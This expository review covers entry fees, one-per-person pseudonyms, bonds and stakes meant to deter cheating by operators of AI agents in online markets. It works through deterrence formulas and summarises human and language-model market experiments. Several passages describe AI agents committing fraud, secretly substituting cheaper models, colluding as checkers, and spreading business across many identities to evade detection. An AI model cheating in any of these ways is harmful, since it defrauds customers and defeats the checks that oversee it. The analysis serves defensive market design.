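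Friedman and Resnick mention refundable bonds only in a footnote. They preferred fees because a bond needs a central authority to decide whether its owner has misbehaved, and Internet users often distrust such authorities. With a fee, each player uses the public record to decide how to treat the other side. This advantage is smaller in practice than in the model, where every defection goes into the record automatically. In a real market, a customer may complain about bad data and the seller may deny it, so someone still has to decide what goes into the record.

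### Fees for anonymous borrowers

Lending raises the same problem, because the lender hands over the money before knowing whether the borrower will repay. Schneider and Taudien's *Credit and Anonymity* (2024) and Li and Wang's *Anonymous Credit* (2023) model borrowers who can open as many accounts as they like. Each account's repayment history is public, but its owner's identity is hidden.

When accounts are free, newcomers pay their dues by getting only small loans. Let $V(n)$ be the value of owning an account that has repaid $n$ loans, and $\beta$ the weight that a borrower gives to the next period. The borrower repays an amount $b$ only if

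$$b \le \beta\,\bigl[V(n+1) - V(0)\bigr].$$

If a new account could borrow as much as an old one, the right-hand side would be zero and nobody would repay. Li and Wang find that credit limits in their basic model have to rise with the age of the account. They also prove that anonymous credit is always worth less to borrowers than credit under true identities, much as free names reduce the value of Friedman and Resnick's market.

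According to Schneider and Taudien, this arrangement works only if lenders offer less than the largest loan that a borrower would repay. If they offer the largest, new accounts get bigger loans, so an old account is worth less, which lowers the amount that anyone would repay. This continues until no lending is left. Each lender ignores how their own generosity reduces the value of everyone else's good record. Friedman and Resnick's veterans need no such restraint, because they profit from exploiting newcomers.

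A fee for each account avoids this problem. Suppose an account costs $\kappa$ to open, and the fees fund a payment of $\tau$ per period to each account in good standing. A borrower who defaults has to buy a new account and misses a payment, so borrowers will repay any debt up to $\kappa + \tau$. For example, if a tenth of the borrowers leave in each period, a fee of 90 funds a payment of 10 and supports debts of up to 100. The fee must be high enough to cover the loan but low enough for borrowing to be worthwhile.

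Schneider and Taudien proved that the best fee allows larger loans than the best reputation scheme at every level of reputation. With their illustrative parameter values, loans are about 85 per cent of the ideal size with a fee, but only 58 per cent without one, even for the longest-standing accounts. But they assume that all borrowers are equally able to repay and equally likely to leave, so Friedman and Resnick's objections to redistributing fees don't arise. The fee is also nearly as large as the loan, which is hard on a borrower who has no money yet. *AgentValve* has the same drawback, since a new seller there pays 50 dollars for 50 dollars' worth of trust.

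Borrowers in these basic models meet at most one lender per period. Schneider and Taudien expect that if borrowers could reach any number of lenders, they would open any number of accounts and the debt limit would fall to zero. Li and Wang studied a version of this attack in which a fraudster can pay to meet more merchants, borrow from them through new accounts and never repay. Merchants respond by keeping loans to new accounts so small that the fraud doesn't cover the cost of the meetings. Requiring a computing puzzle for each new account makes fraud less profitable and so allows larger loans, but honest borrowers have to solve the puzzle too. Li and Wang find that the puzzle can leave borrowers better off when the extra meetings are cheap enough.

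In their model, accounts with a repayment record are safe from this attack, because a household can work for only one merchant at a time and so can keep only one record going. An operator who copies an AI agent may not have this limit, since each copy can work separately and build up its own record.

### When some players hardly notice the fee

A fee deters cheating only if players mind paying it. Friedman and Resnick give each player a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that measures how much the player cares about money, so a fee of $F$ feels like a loss of $\lambda F$. In their example, $\alpha$ is 0.1, poor players have $\lambda = 1$, and rich players have $\lambda = 0.01$. They conclude that a fee large enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor.

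Friedman and Resnick don't give the amounts, but their model implies them. A poor player can gain at most 10 units over a lifetime, so they won't pay more than 10 to join. A rich player who cheats gains 1 unit and has to pay the entry fee $F$ again with probability 0.9, which feels to them like a loss of $0.009F$. The fee therefore deters them only if it is at least about 111.

| Fee | Poor player | Rich player |
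|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | Joins and cooperates | Joins and cheats |
| 10 | Gains nothing by joining | Joins and cheats, since a new name feels like a loss of 0.1 |
| 111 | Stays out, since joining would cost 101 more than it brings | Joins and cooperates |

The better choice between a low and a high fee depends on how many players are rich. If one in ten is rich, a fee of 1.11 gives an average payoff of 0.9, because a tenth of the players defect in each meeting. A fee of 111 leaves only the rich in the market, and the average over everyone who could have joined falls to 0.1. The low fee is therefore better despite the cheating, provided the other players keep trusting new names even though more than half of those names belong to cheats. If nine in ten players are rich, the high fee is better. With more than two levels of wealth, the best fee will often exclude some poor players and still not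 deter the richest.

In this example $\lambda$ applies to the fee but not to the payoffs from the game. That makes sense for an Internet forum, where people misbehave for attention or amusement, but less sense for an operator that cheats for money. If cheating a customer brings in 50 dollars and a new name costs 60, the operator loses 10 dollars however rich it is. A rich operator is harder to deter when it wants something other than the customer's money, such as damage to a competitor. Poor newcomers may also be unable to pay the fee in advance, even if they would earn it back.

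Friedman and Resnick add that the same problem arises among equally wealthy players if some gain more from the game than others. The seller of market reports who made 2,000 dollars from one abandoned name would willingly pay a fee that keeps out a seller of ten-cent database queries. Dues have this problem too. Friedman and Resnick also note that the usual remedies, such as charging customers different prices, don't work in an anonymous market, where nobody can tell whom to charge more.

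### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick preferred a solution without an entry fee. An intermediary gives each person at most one special name, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, for each "arena", such as an auction site or a family of support groups. People can still use ordinary names, but others defect against them, so nobody has a reason to use one. Holders of the special name can't escape a bad record, so the mild rule of punishing only known cheats works again. The stable value goes back to 1, and poor players can join.

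The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts a letter bearing the new name in the envelope, signs the outside and sends it to the intermediary. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant then takes out the letter and shows it to others in the market.

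Cryptographers call this a blind signature. With RSA, a common signature method, the intermediary signs a number $m$ by raising it to a secret power $d$, and anyone can check the result with a public power $e$. All calculations are remainders after division by a large public number. The applicant picks a random number $r$ and sends $m r^e$, which doesn't reveal $m$. The intermediary returns

$$(m r^e)^d = m^d r,$$

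and the applicant divides by $r$ to get the signature $m^d$. The intermediary could still guess who owns a name if it appears in the market right after someone applied. Applicants can prevent this by waiting for a random time before they use it.

An arena can have only one intermediary, unless several share their lists of applicants. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the position, with a fixed price for names and regular audits. Someone also has to decide how large an arena should be. A bad record follows its owner further in a large arena, but so does everything else done under the same name. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a seller of sex toys who doesn't want to sell children's toys under the same name.

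Each applicant signs with a key tied to their true identity, and the intermediary relies on someone having already ensured that each person has only one such key. Douceur's network had no trusted agency to do this. The blind signature hides which pseudonym belongs to which person, but it doesn't prevent someone from holding two keys. For AI agents, the intermediary has to count each person behind them once, however many copies that person runs.

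*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a modern version with the same two requirements. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the person appears under a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can trace their activity. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) builds on Friedman and Resnick's model and adds a reputation that users can't sell or move to a fresh account. A person or company could authorise its AI agents to act under its own verified identity, with a spending limit and an expiry date for each agent. Misconduct by any of these agents would then count against that person or company. Makridis supports the design with a theoretical model and leaves field experiments to future research.

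Friedman and Resnick noted that someone could collect several names by borrowing other people's identities. They expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs once digital keys were in wide use. Idena, a network that gave each verified person one identity, is evidence against this. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Hidden pools of identities soon formed, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid the members to prove periodically that they were distinct people. Idena then adopted a system of stakes.

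People might guard a key more carefully if it also gave access to their bank account. But if they are willing to rent out their identities, an operator can again buy as many names as it wants by paying people to prove that they exist.

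## How large a bond keeps an AI agent honest

Friedman and Resnick set bonds aside because somebody has to decide when an owner has misbehaved. Suppose that a marketplace can do this at least some of the time. It detects a cheating operator with probability $p$ and then confiscates a share $\phi$ of the bond $B$. If the operator gains $G$ by cheating, the bond deters it when

$$p\,\phi\,B \ge G, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad B \ge \frac{G}{p\,\phi}.$$

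The seller of market reports gained 2,000 dollars from one abandoned name. If the marketplace catches half of such sellers and takes the whole bond, the bond must be at least 4,000 dollars. If it takes only a quarter of the bond, the minimum rises to 16,000 dollars.

In this deterrence condition, an operator can lose only its bond. *AME* (2026), a proposal for crediting contributors in generative AI markets, adds the future income that an operator loses when its reputation falls. If that income is worth $L$ today, the condition becomes $p(\phi B + L) \ge G$. If $L$ is 1,500 dollars, the seller of market reports needs a bond of 2,500 dollars instead of 4,000. But $L$ includes only income that the operator can't recover under a new name, so it may be close to zero where names are free and customers trust newcomers.

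### When one bond covers many jobs

The condition also treats cheating as a single event. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that the condition can fail when an operator cheats repeatedly on the same bond. The paper studies networks in which operators stake money and run language models for customers. An operator can secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one ordered and keep the difference. The network reruns a random sample of the answers and confiscates part of the stake when it finds a substitution.

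Each partial confiscation shrinks the stake, so the next penalty is smaller, while the saving from the cheaper model stays the same. If the network takes 20 per cent each time, a stake of 1,000 dollars falls to 800 and then 640, and the penalties fall from 200 dollars to 160 and then 128. A stake that only just meets the condition at the start no longer meets it after the first penalty. To deter a provider from cheating all the time, the stake has to satisfy

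$$p\,\phi\,B \ge G\left(1+\frac{\delta\,p\,\phi}{1-\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is roughly the probability that the provider stays for another round. If the network checks 1 per cent of answers, takes 20 per cent of the stake and has $\delta = 0.95$, the stake must be 3.8 per cent larger than the simple condition requires.

The correction is probably larger in practice. Shang and colleagues count a day as one round and use values of $\delta$ between 0.92 and 0.98, but they estimate that 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of operators leave each day, which implies a $\delta$ of about 0.985 to 0.995. At those values, the stake would have to be 13 to 40 per cent larger.

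The three systems they examined, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS, all pass the one-round test. With $\delta = 0.95$, they estimate that a provider who always cheats would earn more than an honest one, by 5.4 to 8.2 per cent on EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 per cent on VeriLLM, and 1.5 to 2.5 per cent on Sertn AVS. They calculated these figures from model prices and the systems' parameters, not from observed cheating.

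Confiscating the whole stake solves the problem, because the first detected fault ends the relationship. Requiring the provider to top up the stake after every fault would also work, since each round would start with the same amount at risk.

### How reputation changes the temptation to cheat

Gatta and colleagues model an operator that can lose both a stake and a reputation. In each period, customers entrust the agent with business worth $v$, called the volume. The, volume depends on the agent's score and on its maturity, which is the amount of recent evidence behind the score. The operator can work honestly or steal what it can. In the main version of the model, an operator that steals starts again with a newcomer's score and maturity.

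The stake is a fixed share of the volume, and a thief always loses all of it. This means $p\phi = 1$ in the deterrence condition, so the model describes a market with perfect detection and full confiscation. The last column of the table gives a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | Share of the volume that the agent can steal | 1 |
| $f$ | Fee for honest work, per dollar of volume | 0.05 |
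| $\beta$ | Weight of next period's income relative to this period's | 0.9 |
| $s$ | Stake, as a share of the volume | Varies |
| $a$ | Cost of locking up one dollar for one period | 0.02 |
| $R$ | One-time cost of re-entry after a theft | 0 unless stated |

At a return of 5 per cent a year, $a = 0.02$ means the operator locks up the money for about five months. Honest work earns $(f - as)v$ per period, minus the cost of providing good service. A theft brings in $(\theta - s)v - R$.

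An agent with a volume of 1,000 dollars and no stake can steal 1,000 dollars now or earn 50 dollars in every period from now on. With $\beta = 0.9$, those earnings are worth 500 dollars today. Each additional dollar of volume therefore adds a dollar to what the operator can steal but only 50 cents to the value of honest work. A better reputation brings in more volume, so it can make cheating more tempting even though the operator has more to lose.

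The same operator can therefore be honest while its agent is small and steal once the agent has grown. Suppose a newcomer gets 100 dollars of business per period, re-entry costs 200 dollars, and reputation changes slowly enough to treat as fixed. After a theft, the operator would work honestly as a newcomer, which is worth 45 dollars to it today.

| Volume | Value of stealing and starting again | Value of staying honest |
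|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 200 − 200 + 45 = 45 | 100 |
| 310 dollars | 310 − 200 + 45 = 155 | 155 |
| 1,000 dollars | 1,000 − 200 + 45 = 845 | 500 |

### The 62.5 and 97 per cent thresholds

A stake reduces the proceeds of a theft to $1 - s$ per dollar of volume. It also reduces the value of honest work, because the operator has to pay for the locked money in every period. In the example, honest work is then worth $(0.05 - 0.02s)/0.1 = 0.5 - 0.2s$ per dollar of volume. The two are equal when

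$$1 - s = 0.5 - 0.2s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = 0.625.$$

The temptation to steal rises with reputation if the stake is below 62.5 per cent of the volume, and falls with reputation if the stake is higher. Comparing the stake with this threshold shows whether large or small agents are more tempted, but not whether any of them will steal. If re-entry is free, a thief can return as a newcomer and steal again. At a stake of exactly 62.5 per cent, this extra income makes theft the better choice for agents of every size.

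Gatta and colleagues also derive a threshold from the payoffs in a single period. With free re-entry, theft and honest work bring in the same amount when $\theta - s = f - as$, which gives

$$s = \frac{\theta - f}{1 - a} = \frac{0.95}{0.98} \approx 0.969.$$

On a volume of 1,000 dollars, the stake is then 969 dollars. A thief who steals the 1,000 dollars and loses the stake keeps 31 dollars, the same amount an honest operator earns after the cost of locking up the stake.

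The one-period test leaves out future business, so a stake below 97 per cent can still deter an operator with a good reputation. It also leaves out the cost of good service, so an operator with high costs might steal even if the stake were slightly above 97 per cent. But for newcomers, leaving out future business makes no difference if re-entry is free and reputation hardly changes, because a newcomer who steals loses only the stake and can return as a newcomer.

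Between the two thresholds, the answer depends on how much larger the agent is than a newcomer. If a newcomer's volume is $v_0$, the formulas for slowly changing reputations imply that honesty pays when

$$v \ge \frac{\beta(\theta - s)}{(f - as) - (1-\beta)(\theta - s)}\;v_0 .$$

| Stake, as a share of volume | Volume at which honesty starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 62.5% or less | None |
| 70% | 45 times a newcomer's |
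| 80% | 13 times |
| 90% | 4 times |
| 96.9% | A newcomer's own volume |

A market can ask for much smaller stakes if re-entry costs even a modest amount, such as a small entry fee. If a newcomer gets 100 dollars of business per period and re-entry costs 34 dollars, a stake of 62.5 per cent of an agent's business is enough to deter agents of every size. An agent with 10,000 dollars of business could then post 6,250 dollars instead of about 9,690.

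The table applies only if reputations hardly change. A thief who can quickly rebuild a reputation loses less by stealing than the formula gives, and an honest newcomer who expects its reputation to grow has more to lose.

### Results from the full model

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, using a grid of 300 scores by 300 maturities for the broader comparisons. In their baseline, an agent can steal 70 per cent of its volume and earns a fee of 6 per cent. Larger stakes and a higher weight on future income generally narrowed the range of reputations at which theft was the better choice.

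In a run with slowly changing reputation ($\beta = 0.9$ and $a = 0.03$), theft no longer paid at any reputation level once the stake reached 30 per cent of the volume. The one-period test would have required a stake of 61 per cent. But re-entry in this run cost five times the business a newcomer handles in a period. With free re-entry, the formula above implies that agents with up to about a third of the maximum volume would still steal at a 30 per cent stake.

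They compared thieves who had to start again under a new identity with thieves who kept their old identity and its long track record but got a lower score. Theft was generally the better choice over a wider range of reputations for thieves who could keep their identity. A market that lets a caught agent keep its long record may therefore deter theft less than one that makes it start again.

The simple formulas worked well when reputation changed each period by 0.1 per cent of the gap between old and new evidence. They became less accurate as this rate rose to 20 per cent, and temptation no longer rose or fell steadily with reputation. The thresholds of 62.5 and 97 per cent are therefore more useful for markets where reputation reflects a long history than for those where it depends mainly on recent jobs.

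### What a stake costs honest agents

A stake of 62.5 per cent reduces an honest agent's margin in the example from 5 cents per dollar of business to 3.75 cents, and a stake of 97 per cent reduces it to about 3.1 cents. Growth then brings less profit, so the operator has less reason to invest in good service. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that always stays honest, a larger stake never raises the quality it chooses and may lower it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

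If $a > 1 - \beta$, a larger stake can also increase the temptation to steal for agents with a lot of business. The cost of locking up more money in every future period outweighs the larger loss after a theft. In the limit where reputation doesn't change, this doesn't turn any honest agent into a thief as long as honest work stays profitable ($as < f$). Gatta and colleagues leave even larger stakes to future work. In the example, honest work would become unprofitable at a stake of 2.5 times the volume.

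A network can reduce $a$ by accepting collateral that has few other uses. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests letting agents deposit computing time or prepaid model credits, which they forfeit if they break a contract, but it doesn't calculate how large these deposits should be. The benefit is probably limited, because an operator with no other use for its credits would also mind losing them less.

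### AgentCity's stake of 3.8 times the gain

Real markets don't catch every cheat, so they need larger stakes than the model with perfect detection suggests. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a blockchain-based economy in which agents with different owners bid for tasks and each agent is tied to a responsible person. They assume an effective detection probability of 0.805 and confiscate 33 per cent of the stake. The deterrence condition then gives

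$$B \ge \frac{G}{0.805 \times 0.33} \approx 3.76\,G.$$

Ruan and Zhang would require an agent that could steal the full value of a $100,000 mission to stake about $376,000. The stake falls to about $94,000 if the agent could take only a quarter of that value, and to about $28,000 if it could take 7.5 per cent. They recommend tripling all these amounts to allow for errors in the estimates.

The prototype's stakes are much smaller. Its lowest task stake is worth 38 cents, which deters cheating only when the gain is below about 10 cents. Ruan and Zhang say these amounts illustrate the mechanism and don't protect missions with real money at risk.

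Most of the multiple of 3.76 comes from confiscating only a third of the stake. With full confiscation, a stake of 124,000 dollars would be enough. The penalty is the same in both cases, because a third of 376,000 dollars is also about 124,000, so partial confiscation mainly increases the amount that honest agents have to lock up.

Locking up 376,000 dollars for a one-day mission costs about 103 dollars at an annual return of 10 per cent, while Ruan and Zhang put the cost of running the model at 10 cents to a dollar per task. The cost grows with the lock-up period. With AgentCity's detection and confiscation rates, the one-period threshold in the earlier example rises from 97 to 387 per cent of the volume. If locking up a dollar costs 2 cents per period, this stake costs 7.7 cents per dollar of business, more than the 5-cent fee, so honest work loses money. With a one-day lock-up at 5 per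 cent a year, a stake of similar size costs only about 0.05 cents per dollar of business. Stakes much larger than the value of the work are therefore practical when someone can check the job within days, but much less so when misconduct takes months to discover.

### Where the detection rate comes from

The figure of 0.805 is an assumption that depends on other assumptions. Three agents check each output, and two must approve it. Ruan and Zhang assume that an honest checker notices a subtle manipulation half the time, and that each checker has a 12 per cent chance of colluding with the cheat.

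| Colluding checkers | How often this happens | Assumed chance of detection | Chance of detection if two must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 87.5% | 50% |
| One | 27.9% | 75% | 25% |
| Two or three | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 80.5% | 41% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumed chances of detection don't match the voting rule. The 87.5 per cent is the chance that at least one of three honest checkers notices the manipulation, but two must object to block the output. The effective chance of detection therefore falls to about 0.41, and the required stake rises to 7.4 times the gain. The original figure would hold only if a single objection were enough to trigger an investigation and confiscation.

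Ruan and Zhang also calculate that using five checkers instead of three raises the detection rate to 0.934. But if a majority has to object, the rate stays at about 0.39, because each honest checker still misses half of the manipulations.

In the formula behind the collusion rate, 90 per cent of agents would collude without a registration deposit and 12 per cent would collude with a deposit worth 2.50 dollars. Ruan and Zhang say they did not derive these parameters from data. If the deposit had no effect, detection would be about 2 per cent even by their own method, and the stake would have to be more than 140 times the gain.

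Checkers that run on the same language model may also miss the same manipulations. If their judgements are perfectly correlated, Ruan and Zhang find that the chance of detection falls to 0.48 and the required stake rises to 6.3 times the gain. For an agent that produces the right output but wastes computing resources, they put the chance of detection by these checkers at about zero, and they point out that no stake can deter an attack that nobody can detect.

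### Many agents, mistaken penalties and other motives

Although Gatta and colleagues model only one identity at a time, their formulas suggest that an operator with several could be much harder to deter. In the worked example with free re-entry and a stake of 80 per cent, if every newcomer gets 100 dollars of business per period, a single agent with a volume of 2,000 dollars is better off honest. Honest work is worth 680 dollars to it, while theft followed by re-entry is worth 580.

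Now suppose the operator spreads the same 2,000 dollars of business over twenty newcomers. The total stake is still 1,600 dollars, but each newcomer can steal 100 dollars, lose its 80-dollar stake and come back in the next period. The operator gains 20 dollars per agent, or 400 dollars in total, each period, which is worth 4,000 dollars today. The newcomers lack the reputation that helped keep the larger agent honest.

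AgentCity requires a registration stake, in addition to the stake for each task, to discourage operators from creating many identities. Ruan and Zhang set it at 10 per cent of the mission's value for each identity, so ten identities for a 100,000-dollar mission lock up 100,000 dollars. An operator gets the stake back when it deregisters an agent with no pending missions, so the attack can cost much less than the full 100,000 dollars that Ruan and Zhang count. At 5 per cent annual interest, locking up that amount for three months costs 1,250 dollars.

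Those identities could also work as checkers. If an operator controlled half the agents from which the system randomly picks its checkers, effective detection would be 0.39 even with the original detection probabilities, and the required stake would be 7.8 times the gain. The stake therefore has to rise with the number of identities one operator controls, and whoever runs the market usually doesn't know that number.

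Neither model includes honest agents that lose their stakes by mistake. If an honest agent faces a penalty with probability $e$, cheating adds only $p - e$ to its risk, so the condition becomes

$$(p - e)\,\phi\,B \ge G.$$

With AgentCity's figures and an error rate of 1 per cent, an honest agent would lose an average of about 1,260 dollars per 100,000-dollar mission, twelve times the cost of locking up its money for a day. Honest operators would leave unless higher pay covered this loss.

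*TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, does include such losses in its formula for auditors' pay. Auditors earn a reward for voting with the consensus and may lose money for voting against it, and the risk is higher for auditors with a low reputation. Suppose the reward is 1 dollar, the penalty is 10 dollars, and half of all wrong votes are penalised. An honest auditor who is wrong 10 per cent of the time earns an average of 40 cents per vote, and one who is wrong more than about 17 per cent of the time loses money. Any vote against the consensus counts as wrong, so an auditor can also be penalised for being right when the majority is wrong.

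All of these conditions measure the gain from cheating in money, so they don't cover an operator that mainly wants to damage a competitor. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner who accepts the financial loss can keep cheating until someone detects it. A market can use the volume an agent handles to estimate how much it could steal, but not how much a competitor would pay to make the project fail.

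## Experiments with people and simulated agents who can change identity

The calculations behind dues and bonds assume that operators know exactly what cheating is worth and act on it. Sellers may be more honest than this assumption implies, and buyers may not distrust newcomers enough. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments that let people erase a bad record, and a few researchers have begun to put language models in similar markets.

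### People who can erase their ratings for free

Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, had 288 students play up to 20 rounds of a trust game. In each round, a buyer and a seller each start with 10 taler (a laboratory currency, with one taler worth 3.5 euro cents). The buyer sends the seller any part of the 10 taler, the experimenter triples it, and the seller decides how much to send back. If the buyer sends everything and the seller returns half of the 30 taler, both gain, but the seller earns most in that round by returning nothing. The buyer then rates the seller, and later buyers see the ratings.

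Wibral ran eight markets of 12 people under each of three rules. Under the first, sellers had to keep their ratings throughout. Under the second, they could erase their ratings for free before any round, and the buyer then saw only the label "new player". Under the third, people traded without ratings. Half of the people in each market joined after the start, so a "new player" could be a real newcomer.

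| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount buyers sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average profit on what they sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyers' earnings per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' earnings per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

Buyers bore the whole cost of erasable ratings. With only eight markets under each rule, the difference from permanent ratings is statistically borderline (p = 0.09 for the amount sent and 0.06 for the profit), and it's even less certain that erasable ratings are better than none. But Wibral found the same pattern in a simpler game with 48 people under each rule. Sellers shipped 88 per cent of orders when their records were permanent and 69 per cent when they could erase them.

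Buyers made newcomers pay dues by sending them less money, but the dues were too small. They sent "new players" 4.88 taler on average, compared with 7.38 in the markets with permanent ratings. After the first round, about 90 per cent of these "new players" were old sellers who had erased their ratings. These old sellers gave back 10 per cent less than buyers had sent them, while the real newcomers gave buyers a profit of 40 per cent.

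Sellers could therefore still gain by erasing a bad record. Those with one more bad rating than good ones received 3.29 taler on average, so they could expect about 1.6 taler more as a "new player". They erased their ratings in 86 per cent of such cases. Sellers who collected more bad ratings than good ones earned 20.74 taler per round, while those with more good ratings earned 18.39. With permanent ratings, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly.

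The dues newcomers pay on real marketplaces, in the form of lower prices, may also be too low to deter cheating. Wibral cites a field experiment on eBay in which buyers paid 8 per cent more for postcards from an established seller than for matching ones from little-known names. A seller who takes the money for one order and ships nothing could sell the next twelve orders under a new name at an 8 per cent discount and still keep some of what it gained, if the orders were of equal value.

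Wibral didn't charge for erasing ratings, but the results give a rough idea of the fee needed. A 5-taler fee would deter a seller who plans to keep everything and looks only one round ahead, because the extra 1.6 taler is worth 4.8 taler to that seller after tripling. But if the fee drove out the cheats, buyers might go back to sending newcomers 7.38 taler. A new name would then be worth up to 12.3 taler to a seller with a bad record, so 5 taler would be too little. A market that sets its fee while buyers still distrust newcomers may therefore have to raise it later.

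Some sellers were honest without any incentive. In the last round, when ratings no longer mattered, 11 of the 34 sellers who received money still gave the buyer a profit of at least 50 per cent. An operator who registers identities with a script may be less scrupulous. The participants also played for small sums, averaging about 12 euros each. They held only one identity at a time, so the experiment covers whitewashing but not Sybil attacks.

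### Ratings that start at the bottom

In *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, Yamagishi and Matsuda (2003) created a trading market for students in Japan. A seller receives 100 yen, spends between 10 and 100 of it making a product, and keeps the rest. The amount spent is the product's true quality, but the seller can advertise any quality and set any price. The product is worth 1.5 times its true quality to the buyer, who learns the quality only after paying.

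| Market | Participants | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No names or ratings | 14 | 30 |
| Permanent names, no ratings | The same 14 | 71 |
| Permanent ratings, no names | The same 14 | 71 |
| Changeable names, good and bad ratings | 34 | 44 |
| Changeable names, good ratings only | 20 | 48 |
| Changeable names, bad ratings only | 12 | 39 |

In the market with changeable names and both kinds of rating, participants changed names seven times on average, although 38 per cent never did. The most dishonest sellers changed names most often (a correlation of 0.88). Dishonesty was also profitable, as the average seller made 544 yen, while Yamagishi and Matsuda estimated that a completely honest one would have made 117.

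Of the last two markets, one let buyers give only bad ratings, so a new name had the best possible score, and the other let them give only good ratings, so a new name had the worst. In the first five minutes, average quality was 55 in the market with bad ratings and 41 in the market with good ratings. Sellers in the market with bad ratings then began to drop their names, about ten times each during the session, and quality fell. Sellers in the market with good ratings changed names fewer than two times on average, and quality rose to 60 in the last five minutes. This was the only market in which a good reputation clearly raised a seller's profit.

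A market can therefore impose dues through its rating scale, without charging a fee. But Yamagishi and Matsuda's participants had only one name at a time, so they couldn't give themselves good ratings the way an operator with several agents could.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. The markets with permanent and changeable names come from separate experiments, with two groups in the first and five in the others. The statistical tests treat participants as independent even though they traded with each other, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

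Both studies made new names free, so they measure the harm from free identities and not the effect of a price. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, Kamei (2015) studied a related choice by letting players hide their identity. A non-negligible fraction hid theirs, even though a visible record could have earned them a good reputation.

### A stake for language-model sellers

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with AI agents that comes closest to testing a stake, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Their markets had ten sellers and ten buyers and lasted ten rounds, and they repeated each condition five times. All the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

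A good product cost the seller 4 dollars and sold for 8, while a poor one cost 2 dollars and sold for 3. A seller earned 6 dollars by selling a poor product as a good one, but only 4 by selling a good one. In one market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a "warrant" to a product, which put 8 dollars at stake if the seller claimed the product was good. A buyer could pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim, and received the seller's 8 dollars if it was false.

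A seller caught cheating loses 2 dollars on the sale. Cheating earns 2 dollars more than honesty and the stake is 8 dollars, so the deterrence condition is met only if buyers challenge at least a quarter of false claims. Lei and colleagues derive the same threshold.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional stake |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
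| Share of sales that were fraudulent | 13% | 3% |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The number of frauds varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 without the stake and 9.4 with it. Lei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers, in which a similar stake reduced cheating.

### Did the sellers respond to the stake or to the prompt?

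The incentive from the stake alone can't explain this drop. The stake was optional and buyers bought every product on offer, so a seller could cheat without a warrant, earn 6 dollars and risk nothing. Lei and colleagues point out that a rational seller would do this.

In the market without stakes, the sellers were also much more honest than was most profitable. Bad ratings didn't reduce their sales or prices. A seller could have made 54 dollars per round by spending its whole budget on poor products and selling them as good ones, but the average seller made about 12.

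A likely explanation is that the sellers followed the description of the market in their prompt. According to the prompt, buyers had limited budgets and a higher rating might attract more of them, although in practice everything sold. In the market with stakes, the prompt also included a warning about what a seller would lose after a false warranted claim, with "lose" in capitals. A model may become more careful after reading such a warning, even if it could easily avoid the penalty.

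Another part of the experiment supports this explanation. Lei and colleagues let sellers message each other and started the conversation with bad news about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. The news didn't change any actual costs or prices. The researchers expected this pressure to encourage fraud, but the markets without stakes had only 7.4 to 9.8 frauds per run, compared with 45.8 in the original market without messages. The drop was larger than the one seen with the stake. Because sellers received the bad news and the ability to talk at the same time, it isn't clear which one reduced fraud.

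With the stake, there were no frauds after the news about fees and one per run after the news about debt. After the news of a price war, there were 8.0 per run, only slightly fewer than the 9.8 without the stake.

The stake also lacked two costs that real bonds impose on honest sellers. According to the prompt, listing a product used up only its production cost, so posting a stake didn't tie up any money. Buyers always learned the true quality, so an honest seller couldn't lose its stake by mistake.

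The experiment provides little evidence about the price of an identity, because sellers in both markets could clear their ratings for free from a certain round, and the stake applied to each product rather than to each name.

Lei and colleagues asked the GPT-4o sellers in the ratings-only market whether they would take a new identity, and 63 per cent of the answers were yes. But they told every seller, whatever its real record, to imagine having many bad reviews from past fraud, and then offered a fresh start as one of two options. This shows that GPT-4o will often choose to reset its identity when someone suggests it. Wibral's figure of 86 per cent is stronger evidence about people, because those sellers actually erased their ratings during play.

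### Tests with newer agents

No published experiment yet seems to require current models to pay for a new identity. *BazaarBench* (2026) tests five models in 45 runs of a simulated second-hand market, but it varies the agents' instructions, which are either ordinary, add a deadline, or tell the agent to exploit other traders. It can show how often an agent cheats when its user asks it to, which matters here because an operator who wants to cheat can put that instruction in the prompt.

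*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) compares a market that has no penalty with markets where complaints reduce a seller's reputation, rather than a deposit, under several different rules. It also tests whether stating the rule in the prompt is enough to make sellers honest, a check that would have been useful in Lei and colleagues' experiment.

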